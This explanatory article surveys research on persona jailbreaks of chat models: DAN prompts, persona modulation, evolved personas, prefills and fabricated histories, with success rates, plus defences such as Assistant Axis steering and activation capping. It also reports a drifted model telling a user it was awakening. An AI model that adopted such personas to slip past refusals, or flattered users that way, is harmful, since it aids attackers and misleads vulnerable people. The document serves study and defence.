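# Jailbreaks that exploit the persistence of established characters in language models

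## How a chat model plays a character, and how an attacker can set one

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI language model to produce what its safety training teaches it to refuse. Developers train chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a weapon or for a letter of false accusations. Attackers have found many ways around this training. Some translate the request into a language that few people write online, and others use a computer search to find odd strings of text that happen to work. In another family of jailbreaks, the attacker adds to the conversation a character who would comply with the request, and the model continues as that character. The way such a model produces text helps explain why this can work despite safety training.

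### One stream of tokens

A large language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks), called the context, and returns a probability for each token that could come next. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, write this probability as P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), where w₁ … wₙ is the context. A program draws one token from the distribution, adds it to the end of the context and runs the model again, repeating this hundreds or thousands of times for a long answer. The context is the model's only record of what it has written. It includes the model's own words from the second round on, and late in a conversation they may be a large part of it.

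The chat window is built on this process. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, which hosts many openly available models, explains that "the chat is still just a sequence of tokens". Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, similarly describe the model's input as "a single stream of text, partitioned into roles". Software takes the list of messages, each with its speaker's role, and joins them into one text with special markers between them. This format is called the chat template, and the markers are called role tags. The usual roles are system (standing directions, normally at the top), user and assistant. Models learn these tags in training. Two models built from the same base can use different tags, and each performs far worse with the other's. If the software leaves out the final tag, which opens the assistant's turn, the model may continue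 writing the user's message.

Models also adapt to patterns in that stream. If a prompt contains a few example questions answered in some style, a model will often answer a new question in the same style. This adaptation, which doesn't change the model's weights, is called in-context learning. Shanahan and colleagues describe it as the ability to "carry on in the same vein" and base their account of role-play on it.

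### From many speakers to one Assistant

Developers first train a model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. This stage, called pre-training, produces a base model. The text includes novels, interviews, speeches and forum arguments, and predicting any of them well requires some grasp of who is speaking. To continue a story in which two former colleagues want the same job, a model has to track what each of them wants and knows. A base model can therefore continue text in the manner of many different speakers and has no default speaker.

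Before post-training, a language model can already serve as a rough assistant. In early work, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant at the top of the context and let the model continue. Post-training makes that character the default. Developers train the model on dialogues between a user and an assistant, adjusting its weights so that the assistant's turns become more helpful and accurate and less harmful. This produces the Assistant persona, the helpful and harmless character that the model plays unless something in the context leads it to play a different one.

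Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) state this view most clearly in *The Persona Selection Model*, though they credit the idea to earlier writers, including Shanahan and colleagues. In their account, a language model learns during pre-training to simulate many characters, real and fictional, human and machine. Post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant, roughly within the range of characters the model could already play. On this view, a chatbot user is dealing with something like a character in a story, whose traits predict what the chatbot will do.

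Part of the evidence comes from odd results in training. When researchers trained models to write insecure code in answer to ordinary programming tasks, the models began to express a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. Marks and colleagues explain this by asking what sort of person would slip security holes into a stranger's code. A malicious person is one likely answer, so training on such code makes the Assistant more like a malicious person. The same training no longer had that effect when the user's message asked for insecure code outright, because the Assistant was then just doing what the user asked. The explanation fits these results well, but researchers had published them before Marks and colleagues named their theory, so they are weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

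Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on how much of a chatbot's behaviour the Assistant accounts for, and say they are "genuinely uncertain" which is right. At one end, the network is like an operating system with no goals of its own, and everything that looks like a goal belongs to the character running on it. At the other end, the network is a "shoggoth", an alien creature with its own goals that wears the Assistant as a mask. In between, post-training might build a simple "router" that picks which character to play. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter account for general readers, adds that models may become less like characters as post-training grows longer and heavier.

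Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a list of instructions for making a biological weapon, with no chat formatting to mark an Assistant's turn. A model that purely predicted text would have continued the list, but Claude changed the subject every time. They suggest several explanations, including that the Assistant's traits affect everything the model writes. Whichever is right, some resistance to harmful text evidently remains outside the Assistant's turn, so an attacker who replaces the Assistant with another character does not necessarily remove it.

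### What it means for a character to be established

In a harmless example from Hugging Face's guide, the system message tells the model to answer in the style of a pirate, and the user asks how many helicopters a person can eat in one sitting. The answer begins "Matey, I'm afraid I must inform ye that humans cannot eat helicopters" and stays in pirate speech to the end. The instruction starts the voice, but after a sentence or two the context also contains pirate speech in the assistant's own turn, which makes more pirate speech the most likely continuation.

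Shanahan and colleagues compare the model to a player in a game of twenty questions who never settles on an object and only gives answers that fit the earlier ones, and they warn against picturing it as an actor who has studied a part. If you ask this player to reveal the object and then regenerate the reply, you may get a different object that fits the earlier answers equally well. Similarly, the model holds a range of possible characters, which narrows with each new stretch of dialogue. A character is established when the context leaves little probability for any other.

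Asvin G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, measured something close to this narrowing in Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. He had the model say what it thinks about when it looks at the stars, once each as a pirate captain, a noir detective and a drill sergeant. He then fed each answer back to the model under two different system messages, the original role and a plain instruction to be a helpful assistant, and recorded the model's surprise at each token, defined as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that token. Over the first twenty tokens, average surprise was two to three times as high under the assistant message as under the role, but by the eightieth token the ratio had shrunk. The assistant message didn't tell the model to expect a pirate, so the pirate's earlier words had partly served as that instruction.

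G. offers a reading of this in terms of Bayes' rule, and marks it as speculative. Suppose that the model weighs two hypotheses about who is speaking, the Assistant and the pirate. Then the evidence adds up token by token:

log odds of pirate over Assistant, after the text = log odds before the text + the sum, over all tokens, of (surprise under the Assistant − surprise under the pirate)

Post-training sets the first term on the right strongly in the Assistant's favour. Each token that a pirate would be more likely than the Assistant to write adds a little to the sum, and enough of them outweigh the starting advantage. If this is roughly how models work, an attacker can overcome a strong default with more text or with text that is stronger evidence for another character. The experiment can't establish this, because it covers only one question, three roles and one model, and the falling surprise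 could reflect the model adjusting to a vocabulary without inferring who is speaking.

The simple formula does not explain another result from the same study. G. had the model play various characters and asked it, in character, whether it had written a given text. For the characters furthest from the Assistant, such as the pirate and the dragon, the best predictor of the answer was how surprising the text was to the character compared with how surprising it was to the Assistant. Which character had actually written the text was a weaker predictor. G. tried 22 other characters in the Assistant's place, and none predicted the answers as consistently. So the Assistant seems to remain a reference point inside the model even while the model plays another character.

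### Where in the context a character can sit

An attacker can set a character in four places. The first is an instruction in the system or user message that describes the character and tells the model to play it. In a jailbreak, this instruction is called a persona prompt, and the character is someone who answers everything. The second is a set of example dialogues. A series of questions answered in a pirate's voice, for example, teaches the model that voice through in-context learning, without a description of the character. Many-shot jailbreaking does this with a long series of harmful questions and compliant answers.

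The other two places are in the assistant's own turns. The first is the assistant's earlier messages. A programmer who calls a model directly usually sends the whole list of messages each time, including the assistant's, and can insert pirate talk that the model never produced. Jailbreaks use such fabricated histories to make it appear that the model has already complied. The second place is the start of the answer itself. Hugging Face's software has a setting that leaves the final assistant message open so that the model continues it. Programmers use this opening text, called a prefill, for innocent purposes such as making sure that an answer comes in a particular data format, but an attacker can use it to begin an answer in a compliant way. Marks and colleagues think that many jailbreaks rely on the principle that an answer that starts out helpful will continue to be helpful.

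The chat template marks words that a caller puts in the assistant's turn the same way as words the model wrote, but the model may still distinguish them. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured the entropy of post-trained models' next-token predictions, meaning how widely the models spread probability across possible tokens. Entropy was three to four times lower when the models continued their own text than when they read text from elsewhere, and lowest when the default Assistant was reading text it had written. When asked, Llama-3.1-70B could also report that someone else had written the beginning of its answer. G. and Lindsey suggest that a defence against prefilling might use this signal. They tested no current frontier models, and a model that can detect a planted sentence when asked may well continue it anyway if the question never comes up.

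### Counting successes

Researchers compare jailbreaks by attack success rate, or ASR. They take a set of harmful requests, apply the attack to each, and pass the model's outputs to a judge, which labels each output a success or a failure. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, define the judge as a function from a response and a request to 1 or 0. It may be a person, a simple search for phrases of refusal, or a judge model, meaning a language model or classifier that does the labelling. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the usual formula. For n requests, with up to K tries at each,

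ASR = (number of requests for which at least one try earns a 1 from the judge) / n

An ASR of 60% thus means that the attack worked at least once on 60% of requests, not that 60% of all answers were harmful. The figure means little without the number of tries and the method of judging answers. For example, Nguyen and colleagues scored one attack at 96.0% with a phrase search and at 2.7% with a judge model.

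### A new character or a missing refusal

When a persona prompt gets a model to answer a harmful request, one explanation is that the model has taken on the character. *Blind Compliance* (2026), a study of a popular set of persona prompts, contrasts them with the older practice of jailbreaking a phone, which opens up the machine underneath the manufacturer's restrictions. A persona prompt produces a version of the trained model with a new identity and does not uncover a true model beneath the polite one. Shanahan and colleagues made a similar point in 2023, arguing that a base model can support disagreeable characters, none of which is its authentic voice.

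The other, more modest explanation is that the model goes on much as before and the attack has only moved it past its refusal. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) cites earlier work that found separate internal signals for judging a request harmful and for the refusal that normally follows. Some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal but leave the harm signal in place. Marks and colleagues describe something similar for the computer-generated strings of gibberish that break a model's safety training. They doubt that the model takes these strings as evidence of a more obliging Assistant. They think it is still simulating the Assistant "but doing so badly", as a character in a story might misbehave because the author is drunk.

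Character and refusal may also interact. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) reports an experiment on 313 safety prompts in which researchers shifted a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, towards a compliant persona. In a Llama model, refusals fell from 97.4% to 1.6%. Adding the refusal signal back at an early layer did not restore refusals, and adding it at a late layer restored them only partly. Removing the persona signal at a late layer brought refusals back to 96.8%, while removing a random signal had no effect. This is good evidence that a persona can switch off refusal from upstream in the computation, at least in that model. It is weaker evidence about jailbreaks, because an attacker who types a prompt does not edit activations, and some of the answers that replaced refusals were degenerate text rather than harmful help.

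The two explanations predict different behaviour outside the harmful answer. If the model has taken on a character, that character should also show in its tone, its answers to harmless questions and later turns, and reminding the model who the Assistant is should reverse much of the attack's effect. If the attack has only bypassed a refusal, the rest of the Assistant's behaviour should be intact, and the refusal might return at the next request or even halfway through the answer. The two cases cannot be distinguished by ASR alone, because a judge scores both as 1.

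## Persona prompts against GPT-4, Claude 2 and Vicuna

Persona prompts are among the oldest jailbreaks of chatbots, and amateurs seem to have written most of the early ones. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen et al., 2023) collects 1,405 jailbreak prompts posted on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites from December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, to December 2023. The most widely copied family descends from "DAN", short for "do anything now", and its earliest prompt in the collection dates from 8 January 2023. These prompts tell ChatGPT that it is now a different character and repeat that this character doesn't have to follow OpenAI's rules. Later families added other devices, such as a fictional world or a claim of special access.

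Shen and colleagues tried 55 of the prompts on GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, with 390 questions that OpenAI's policies ruled out. The model answered 69% of the time on average, and almost always with the best prompt. Without a jailbreak prompt it still answered 41% of the time, because it answered many of the milder questions, such as those about political lobbying. By November 2023 OpenAI had changed ChatGPT so that about 71% of the prompts worked less than one time in ten. But when Shen and colleagues changed a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts, the prompts' success rate rose from 48% to 86%. The new safeguard seems to have recognised the wording of particular prompts, while the model remained nearly as likely to play DAN as before.

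### A persona fitted to each request

In *Scalable And Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks For Language Models Via Persona Modulation*, Pour, Shah and colleagues (2023) chose characters to suit the request, unlike DAN, a character who will answer anything. In persona modulation, the attacker describes someone who would plausibly go along with one kind of harmful request, then puts the question to that person. A seller of miracle cures, for instance, would have few qualms about making false medical claims. On G.'s Bayesian reading, a close fit between character and question should help the attack, because a compliant answer is what that character would write.

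Writing such a prompt by hand took between one and four hours, so Pour and colleagues had GPT-4 do it. For each of 43 categories of harm, from copyright infringement to terrorism, GPT-4 wrote the questions, the personas and the prompts that set them up. Fifteen attacks took less than ten minutes and cost less than two dollars. GPT-3.5 generally failed at this in early trials, so the team expected more capable models to write better attacks. They did not publish the prompts.

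GPT-4 gave harmful answers 0.23% of the time without the persona prompts and 42.5% of the time with them. The same prompts also worked on Anthropic's Claude 2, at a rate of 61.0%, and on Vicuna, an open-weight model built on Meta's LLaMA, at 35.9%. These results are from 2023, and the models are now many generations old, so the rates don't show how a current model would respond.

Pour and colleagues checked their judge model against their own labels on 300 answers. Of the answers it flagged, 91% were harmful, but it missed about a third of the harmful ones, so they treat their rates as lower bounds. If the judge made errors at the same rate on GPT-4's answers, GPT-4's true rate of harmful answers would be closer to 60%.

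The averages also hide very large differences between subjects. This selection gives the percentage of answers that the judge called harmful:

| Category | GPT-4 | Claude 2 | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoting xenophobia | 97.8 | 100.0 | 91.1 |
| Promoting disinformation campaigns | 77.8 | 86.7 | 84.4 |
| Encouraging tax evasion | 77.8 | 53.3 | 71.1 |
| Supporting terrorist activities | 8.9 | 73.3 | 8.9 |
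| Promoting harassment or bullying | 2.2 | 75.6 | 0.0 |
| Spreading computer malware | 13.3 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| Encouraging theft | 0.0 | 8.9 | 0.0 |
| All 43 categories | 42.5 | 61.0 | 35.9 |

Rates of harmful responses tend to be high for prompts that seek harmful opinions and low for those that seek usable instructions, though tax evasion is an exception. Claude 2 gave harmful responses more often than GPT-4 overall, largely because it expressed hostility, including support for violence, on subjects where GPT-4 mostly didn't.

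The questions may explain much of this pattern, because many of those GPT-4 wrote asked for nothing harmful. One was about how information can be used, and another was about the roles of men and women in society. The Assistant would answer either one harmlessly, so a rate near zero before modulation doesn't mean that the model was refusing. With a persona in place, Claude 2 praised blackmail in response to the first and defended male rule in response to the second, so the harm came from the character's views. Pour and colleagues acknowledge that some questions were only loosely related to their topics, such as one about methods of population control that GPT-4 wrote for advocacy of genocide.

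The 42.5% is therefore rather good evidence that a description can change who seems to be speaking, since the model could have answered a mild question mildly. It is weaker evidence that a persona gets past a refusal, because the model probably wouldn't have refused many of the questions anyway. Commenting on the team's own summary on the AI Alignment Forum, Roger Dearnaley offered a more modest reading, in which a model that is repeatedly asked what an unreasonable person would say about a bad thing will often end up answering. A model can do that in much the same way as a novelist, without the character affecting what it writes next.

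These rates all come from the automated attack. A person could get better results by spending 10 to 30 minutes adjusting the generated prompts, and the team used this method to get GPT-4 to produce instructions for making methamphetamine. This is a clear failure of the training meant to prevent such output, but a single success doesn't show how often the manual method works.

### Personas evolved to avoid refusal

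Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts*, set out to build a stronger attack, but their experiment also better isolates the effect of the character. Their personas were unrelated to any particular request, and when they tested a persona alone, they left the wording of the request unchanged. They developed the personas with a genetic algorithm, a search modelled loosely on natural selection, starting from 35 descriptions of characters from novels and films with names and backgrounds removed. A language model blended and rewrote the descriptions over 40 rounds, and after each round a program kept those that drew the fewest refusals.

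The winning personas were playful or poetic, not villainous. On AdvBench, a standard set of 520 harmful requests, they cut GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate from 98.7% to 1.3% and GPT-4o's from 99.2% to 0.8%. The paper's headline figure, a cut of 50 to 70%, is closer to the results on a second set of prompts when the personas were tested on models other than the ones they evolved on. The persona from GPT-4o-mini lowered GPT-4o's refusal rate from 90.9% to 18.6%, and the one from GPT-4o lowered that of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, from 84.4% to 29.1%. Llama-3.1-8B's rate fell less, from 93.4% to 74.7%.

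On AdvBench, the rate of harmful answers rose only from 4.8% to 5.0% for GPT-4o-mini and from 3.7% to 4.4% for GPT-4o. Zhang and colleagues' examples help explain how refusals could vanish with so little effect. Asked to teach identity theft, the model stayed in its whimsical character, joked that this was off limits and moved on to password managers. The program counted only explicit refusals, so it missed this one. The persona replaced the Assistant's voice but left most of its judgement in place, so quoting the drop in refusals as a jailbreak success rate is a serious misreading.

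The personas had more effect when combined with other attacks. One existing attack rewrites a request so that it seems to have a legitimate purpose. Used alone, it got harmful answers from GPT-4o-mini on 48.1% of AdvBench requests, compared with 68.1% when the persona was added. On GPT-4o the rate rose from 54.6% to 71.2%. The persona also helped an attack that spells the request in a form of Arabic transliteration, raising its success rate on GPT-4o-mini from 42.5% to 68.1%. Zhang and colleagues put the typical gain at 10 to 20% and suggest that a persona makes other attacks easier by weakening refusal. However, on the second set of prompts, one older attack did slightly worse on GPT-4o with a persona (40.7%) than without one (43.1%).

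They then ran the search again on GPT-4o-mini, this time keeping the personas that produced the most harmful answers. The search settled on a cunning manipulator who hides selfish motives behind charm. On the second set of prompts, this character raised harmful answers from 22.5% to 45.1%, compared with 28.8% for the playful one, but it added nothing to the attack that supplies a legitimate purpose. A wicked character therefore seems to produce more harm than a silly one. However, the comparison involves only two personas, and the judge's instructions covered offensive as well as dangerous content, so a menacing tone could account for some of the increase.

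### Character or cover story

Besides introducing a character, a typical persona prompt may move the request into a new setting, give it a respectable purpose, ask for a certain format and put several hundred words before the question. To isolate the character's effect, a researcher would need to test the story without the character and the character without the story, keeping the request the same. A further control would keep the story but replace the character with an honest one, or with one unrelated to the subject. Pour and colleagues ran none of these controls and only compared results with and without the full persona prompt.

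*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* comes closest. Its team split four role-play prompts into a persona, a scenario and a set of instructions about the answer, and tried all eight combinations on 457 harmful requests. The rates below are averages over three small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B:

| Added to the request | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.9 |
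| Persona | 17.7 |
| Scenario | 19.3 |
| Instructions | 26.4 |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5 |
| Persona and instructions | 50.9 |
| Scenario and instructions | 65.8 |
| All three | 80.2 |

The persona alone added less than four points to the bare request. The scenario and instructions reached 65.8% without a persona, so most of the effect of these prompts doesn't need one. But the persona added 31 points when the scenario was already present, and 14 when both the scenario and the instructions were. Its contribution depends on the rest of the prompt, so it makes little sense to assign it a fixed share of a jailbreak's success. The gains from combining Zhang and colleagues' personas with other attacks are consistent with this.

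This is harder to apply to Pour and colleagues' personas. The characters in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* are professionals, such as a threat analyst and an intelligence colonel, and the persona text includes their assignment. Preparing a briefing already gives the colonel part of a cover story, and nothing about his job suggests that he would want to help a criminal. None of the three studies changed only the character's morals while keeping the story fixed, which would be the most direct test of persona modulation.

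Zhang and colleagues ran two smaller checks. First, they had GPT-4o paraphrase the persona, keeping the character but changing the words. Refusals on AdvBench rose only to 30.2% on GPT-4o-mini and 26.7% on GPT-4o. Most of the effect survived the new wording, as it should if the description matters, but some of it depended on exact phrases. They also tried adding a system message saying that the assistant knows right from wrong and won't easily adopt a bad persona. This raised refusals on GPT-4o from 0.8% to 48.5%, as the character explanation predicts, but on GPT-4o-mini only from 1.3% to 5.0%. Prompts and outputs alone may never settle whether the character explanation is right, and *The Assistant Axis* (2026) later tracked a persona jailbreak inside the network.

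Models also play bad characters rather poorly. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had leading models play 800 fictional characters and used language models to mark each performance down for departures from the character's stated traits. Average scores fell from 3.21 for moral paragons to 2.62 for villains, with the largest drop between flawed but decent people and selfish ones. The models had particular trouble with deceit and manipulation, often substituting crude aggression. *RoleCDE* (2026) also found that models tend to fall back on their trained values when these conflict with a role's. A seeded villain is therefore likely to have a villain's manner but keep much of the Assistant's conduct, like the whimsical character who wouldn't teach identity theft.

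Roles can also make a model safer. *Simple Role Assignment is Extraordinarily Effective for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that giving DeepSeek-V3 a role such as a mother or a judge helped cut its unsafe answers to a set of jailbreak prompts from 81.4% to 3.6%. The method also had critics in such roles revise the drafts, so here too something other than the character could account for part of the drop.

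## Measuring distance from the default assistant inside the network

It is hard to tell from a model's outputs whether it has taken on a character or merely stopped refusing. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues studied three open-weight chat models, Google's Gemma 2 27B (27 billion weights), Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. In each they found a direction in the activations that tracks how close the model is to its default Assistant persona. They used this direction to weaken persona jailbreaks and to follow a model's position along it during a conversation.

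### From 275 characters to one direction

At each layer, a model represents every token as a list of several thousand numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. If playing a pirate puts the model in a different state from playing an accountant, the points for the two characters should on average lie in different places.

Lu and colleagues listed 275 characters with help from a Claude model, from editor and gamer to oracle, ghost and hive. They wrote five system prompts for each character and asked the same 240 questions under each prompt, for 1,200 answers per character. The questions asked for opinions that should vary with the speaker, such as what to think of people who take credit for others' work. A judge model sorted the answers by whether the model was fully in character, partly in character while still calling itself an AI, or not in character at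 all. For each character, the team averaged the activations separately over the answers in the first two groups, leaving out characters with too few usable answers. They called these averages role vectors and got between 377 and 463 of them from each model.

The team used principal component analysis to find the main pattern in the role vectors. This standard technique finds the direction in which a set of points is most spread out, then the direction at right angles to it that covers most of the remaining spread, and so on. The first direction was much the same in all three models, with evaluators, reviewers and consultants at one end and bards, ghosts and leviathans at the other. The models' ordinary answers, given without an assigned character, fell almost at the consultants' extreme, but nearer the middle on the other leading directions. So the characters differed mainly in how much they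 resembled the Assistant. The team hadn't built this into the analysis, though a very different list of characters might have produced a different main direction.

The definition of the Assistant Axis itself is simpler and needs no component analysis:

Assistant Axis = mean activation of the default Assistant − mean of the role vectors

The first mean comes from answers to the same 240 questions, asked with no system prompt or with one that tells the model to be itself. The second uses only answers that were fully in character. The axis therefore points from the average character towards the Assistant. Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. At the middle layer, the axis and the first principal component had a cosine similarity above 0.71 in every model. The team recommends the difference of means because a model's first component may have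 nothing to do with the Assistant, and in an older Llama model the connection was unclear.

Much of this structure seems to predate post-training. When the base version of Gemma was given the chat version's answers, its role vectors were almost identical to the chat model's (similarities above 0.99). This may only mean that a base model can tell characters apart by their words, as any good predictor of text must. In a more informative test, the team pushed two base models along the axis and had them complete phrases such as "My job is to". The completions shifted towards therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals, and away from religious callings. This fits Marks and colleagues' view that post-training selects and refines a character the model could already play.

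### Pushing a persona jailbreak back towards the Assistant

A direction can correlate with a behaviour without influencing it, so researchers test for influence by adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model is writing, a method known as steering. When Lu and colleagues steered models away from the Assistant, the models became more likely to adopt an assigned role fully. When Qwen was told to be a debugger and asked its name, it normally answered that it was Qwen, a language model. With steering, it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering often led to mystical, theatrical prose, even when the role was a statistician or an accountant.

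The team tested jailbreaks with 1,100 pairs of persona prompts and questions from Pour and colleagues' dataset. The models gave harmful answers to between 65.3% and 88.5% of the pairs, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when given only the question. The judge model agreed with a human on 91.6% of a sample of 200 answers. Steering towards the Assistant greatly reduced harmful answers, and steering away increased them slightly, though there wasn't much room for an increase.

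Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, report a similar test on Qwen 3 32B, with a well-known persona prompt and 315 harmful requests in each of nine languages. Without steering, the model gave clear and useful help with 51.1% of the requests. That share fell to 22.9% with strong steering towards the Assistant and rose to 57.7% with steering away from it.

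The steered models usually answered the question harmlessly instead of refusing, which suggests that steering removed the character more than it restored a refusal. For example, Lu and colleagues had Qwen play a tax-evading business owner and asked it how to reduce overhead costs. It recommended shell companies in tax havens, but with steering it suggested negotiating better contracts with suppliers. The question is innocent in itself, like many of Pour and colleagues' questions.

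Distance from the Assistant is also distinct from willingness to refuse. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* compared directions in two smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The refusal direction was nearly perpendicular to the Assistant Axis, with similarities of −0.12 and −0.06, and so was the direction for a compliant persona, at 0.10 and 0.13. A model could therefore become much more compliant while its position on the axis barely changed, and a monitor that tracked only the axis might miss this. However, directions that are perpendicular in one layer can still affect each other in later layers, as the compliant persona did when it suppressed refusal.

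### Activation capping

Steering acts on every token, including those where nothing is wrong, and can make a model less capable. Lu and colleagues therefore designed a gentler method, activation capping, which acts only when the model is too far from the Assistant. At each chosen layer it updates the activations as follows:

h ← h − v·min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the list of activations for a token, v is the Assistant Axis and τ is a threshold. To compute ⟨h, v⟩, multiply the two lists entry by entry and add the results. If v has length 1, this sum is the projection of h onto v, which is the model's position along the axis.

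Suppose τ = 5 and the projection is 2. Then ⟨h, v⟩ − τ is −3, which is below 0, so the formula subtracts −3v from h. This adds 3v and raises the projection to 5. If the projection is 7, the difference is 2, the minimum of 2 and 0 is 0, and h does not change. Despite its name, the cap sets a minimum for the model's resemblance to the Assistant. It does not change the parts of h at right angles to the axis.

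The team chose the threshold by looking at the projections of 912,000 answers, some by the default Assistant and some in character. The 25th percentile worked best. It was close to the default Assistant's average, so a threshold there probably alters some ordinary Assistant answers too. Capping had to cover several layers at once to be useful. The best settings used layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama. The team didn't report capping results for Gemma.

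With these settings, harmful answers to the persona prompts fell by nearly 60%, though Anthropic, which supported the work, reports roughly 50% in its summary. Four benchmarks, covering instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence, showed no meaningful loss of ability, and some settings improved the scores slightly. But the team chose the settings for their results on these same tests, which probably makes the method look slightly better than it is. The reduction is also relative, so a 60% cut from the original rates of 65.3% to 88.5% would still leave about 26% to 35% of answers harmful.

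Four benchmarks can't rule out other side effects. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) tested 67 behaviours in three models and found that steering one of them typically changed 22 to 33 others. Much of this was a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers, which a mathematics test would hardly detect. Capping should disturb less than constant steering because it often makes no change, but nobody seems to have tested it on so many behaviours.

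Capping still allowed some role-play. When Lu and colleagues gave Qwen a jailbreak that cast it as an information broker who helps with insider trading, the capped model accepted the part but refused the harmful requests or steered the user towards legal alternatives. It kept the character's manner but little of its conduct, much like Zhang and colleagues' playful personas.

### Persona drift without an attacker

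A model can also move away from the Assistant when nobody is trying to jailbreak it, which Lu and colleagues call persona drift. To study it, they had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns about coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI. The target models received no system prompt. They stayed close to the Assistant in coding conversations and usually in writing conversations too. They drifted much further when users confided emotional problems or pressed them about their own consciousness.

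In one such conversation, a simulated user became convinced that Qwen was awakening and mentioned that family members were worried. Qwen had by then drifted far from the Assistant, and it replied that the user was "touching the edges of something real". When the team replayed the same user messages with capping, Qwen hedged its claims and nudged the user towards healthier behaviour. Drift can evidently do harm without any seeded character. Capping can reduce that harm, although the evidence comes from only a handful of replayed conversations.

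The coding result may not extend to longer work. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark for persona drift in long sessions where an AI agent writes code, found that responses moved away from the usual helpful-assistant style. It measures drift in the model's answers, not its activations, so the two studies may be measuring different things.

### How much one turn carries into the next

If an established character controls what follows, a model that has moved away from the Assistant should behave differently on the next turn. Lu and colleagues tested this by combining each of the 275 characters with ten harmless questions, which gave 2,750 opening turns. They followed each opening with each of 440 harmful questions, for a total of more than a million combinations per model. They compared the model's position on the axis during the opening answer with the share of harmful answers on the second turn.

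The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, so position accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation in harm (the correlation squared). Openings near the Assistant's end of the axis very rarely led to harmful answers, while those far from it led to anything from almost none to a great many. The angel and the demon, for example, were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Moving away from the Assistant seems to make harmful answers possible, and whether they occur then depends largely on the new character's morals.

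A separate direction for malice might capture this difference. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) examined a model trained to be evil. The model's activations moved sharply along an "evil" direction when a persona jailbreak succeeded, but stayed near their usual level when a direct harmful request failed. This is consistent with the demon differing from the angel in a way the Assistant Axis doesn't measure. But a model trained on evil behaviour may represent evil characters more distinctly than an ordinary model does.

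In the second-turn experiment, the same harmful question got different answers depending on what came before it. This could mean that the character lasted, but the instruction to play it was still in the context on the second turn. That instruction alone could have produced both the opening answer's distance from the Assistant and the harmful answer that followed. To separate the effect of the instruction from that of the opening answer, the researchers would have had to delete the instruction and keep the answer.

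Another result from the same study is evidence against persistence. Lu and colleagues turned about 15,000 user messages from the drift conversations into numerical summaries of their meaning, and used these to predict where the model's next answer would fall on the axis. The latest message alone accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation (R²) in position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous answer. Answers tended to be near the Assistant after requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits, and further away after emotional disclosures, demands for a particular literary voice and questions about the model's inner experience.

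Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends more on the latest message than on its previous position. They found that the message predicts the model's position better than it predicts the change in position. The reverse would be expected if each message moved the model some distance from where it already was, so that the moves added up. The result is fairly strong evidence against a simple picture in which an attacker pushes the model a little further from the default assistant with every turn.

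The result is much weaker evidence that earlier turns don't matter. Someone on the tenth turn of a conversation about grief is probably still writing about grief, so the latest message also carries information about the previous nine. When consecutive messages are this similar, the model's position changes little between turns, and much of that change may be noise that no message could predict. The team also didn't test how much adding the previous position would improve a prediction based on the latest message. The low 10% figure is therefore compatible with a moderate influence from earlier turns.

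### When the instruction stays and when it goes

The information broker example shows a character fading more directly. After the jailbreak, Qwen moved far from the Assistant and gave unethical help. Questions about the broker's background, which required Qwen to make up a life story, moved it further away. Requests for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research, brought it back. After enough of these requests, Qwen was within the Assistant's normal range, and when the user asked about obtaining a fake passport, it refused in half of the repeated runs.

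The jailbreak was still in the context at that point, so neither the instruction nor the broker's earlier words were enough to keep the model in character. Lu and colleagues describe the Assistant as an attractor, a state to which the model tends to return. G.'s formula offers a similar account. The Assistant would be likely to write each practical, helpful explanation, so each one counts as evidence for the Assistant. On this reading, the model's own words influence what follows, but they can reinforce either the character or the Assistant. One conversation with one model can't establish this.

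Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, studied the reverse case, in which the instruction disappears but the character's words remain. The character, Paul, was a personal agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Because of a software quirk, the model received Paul's description only at the start of a session, though the whole conversation stayed in its context. After some automated check-ins, the agent began to refer to Paul as someone else.

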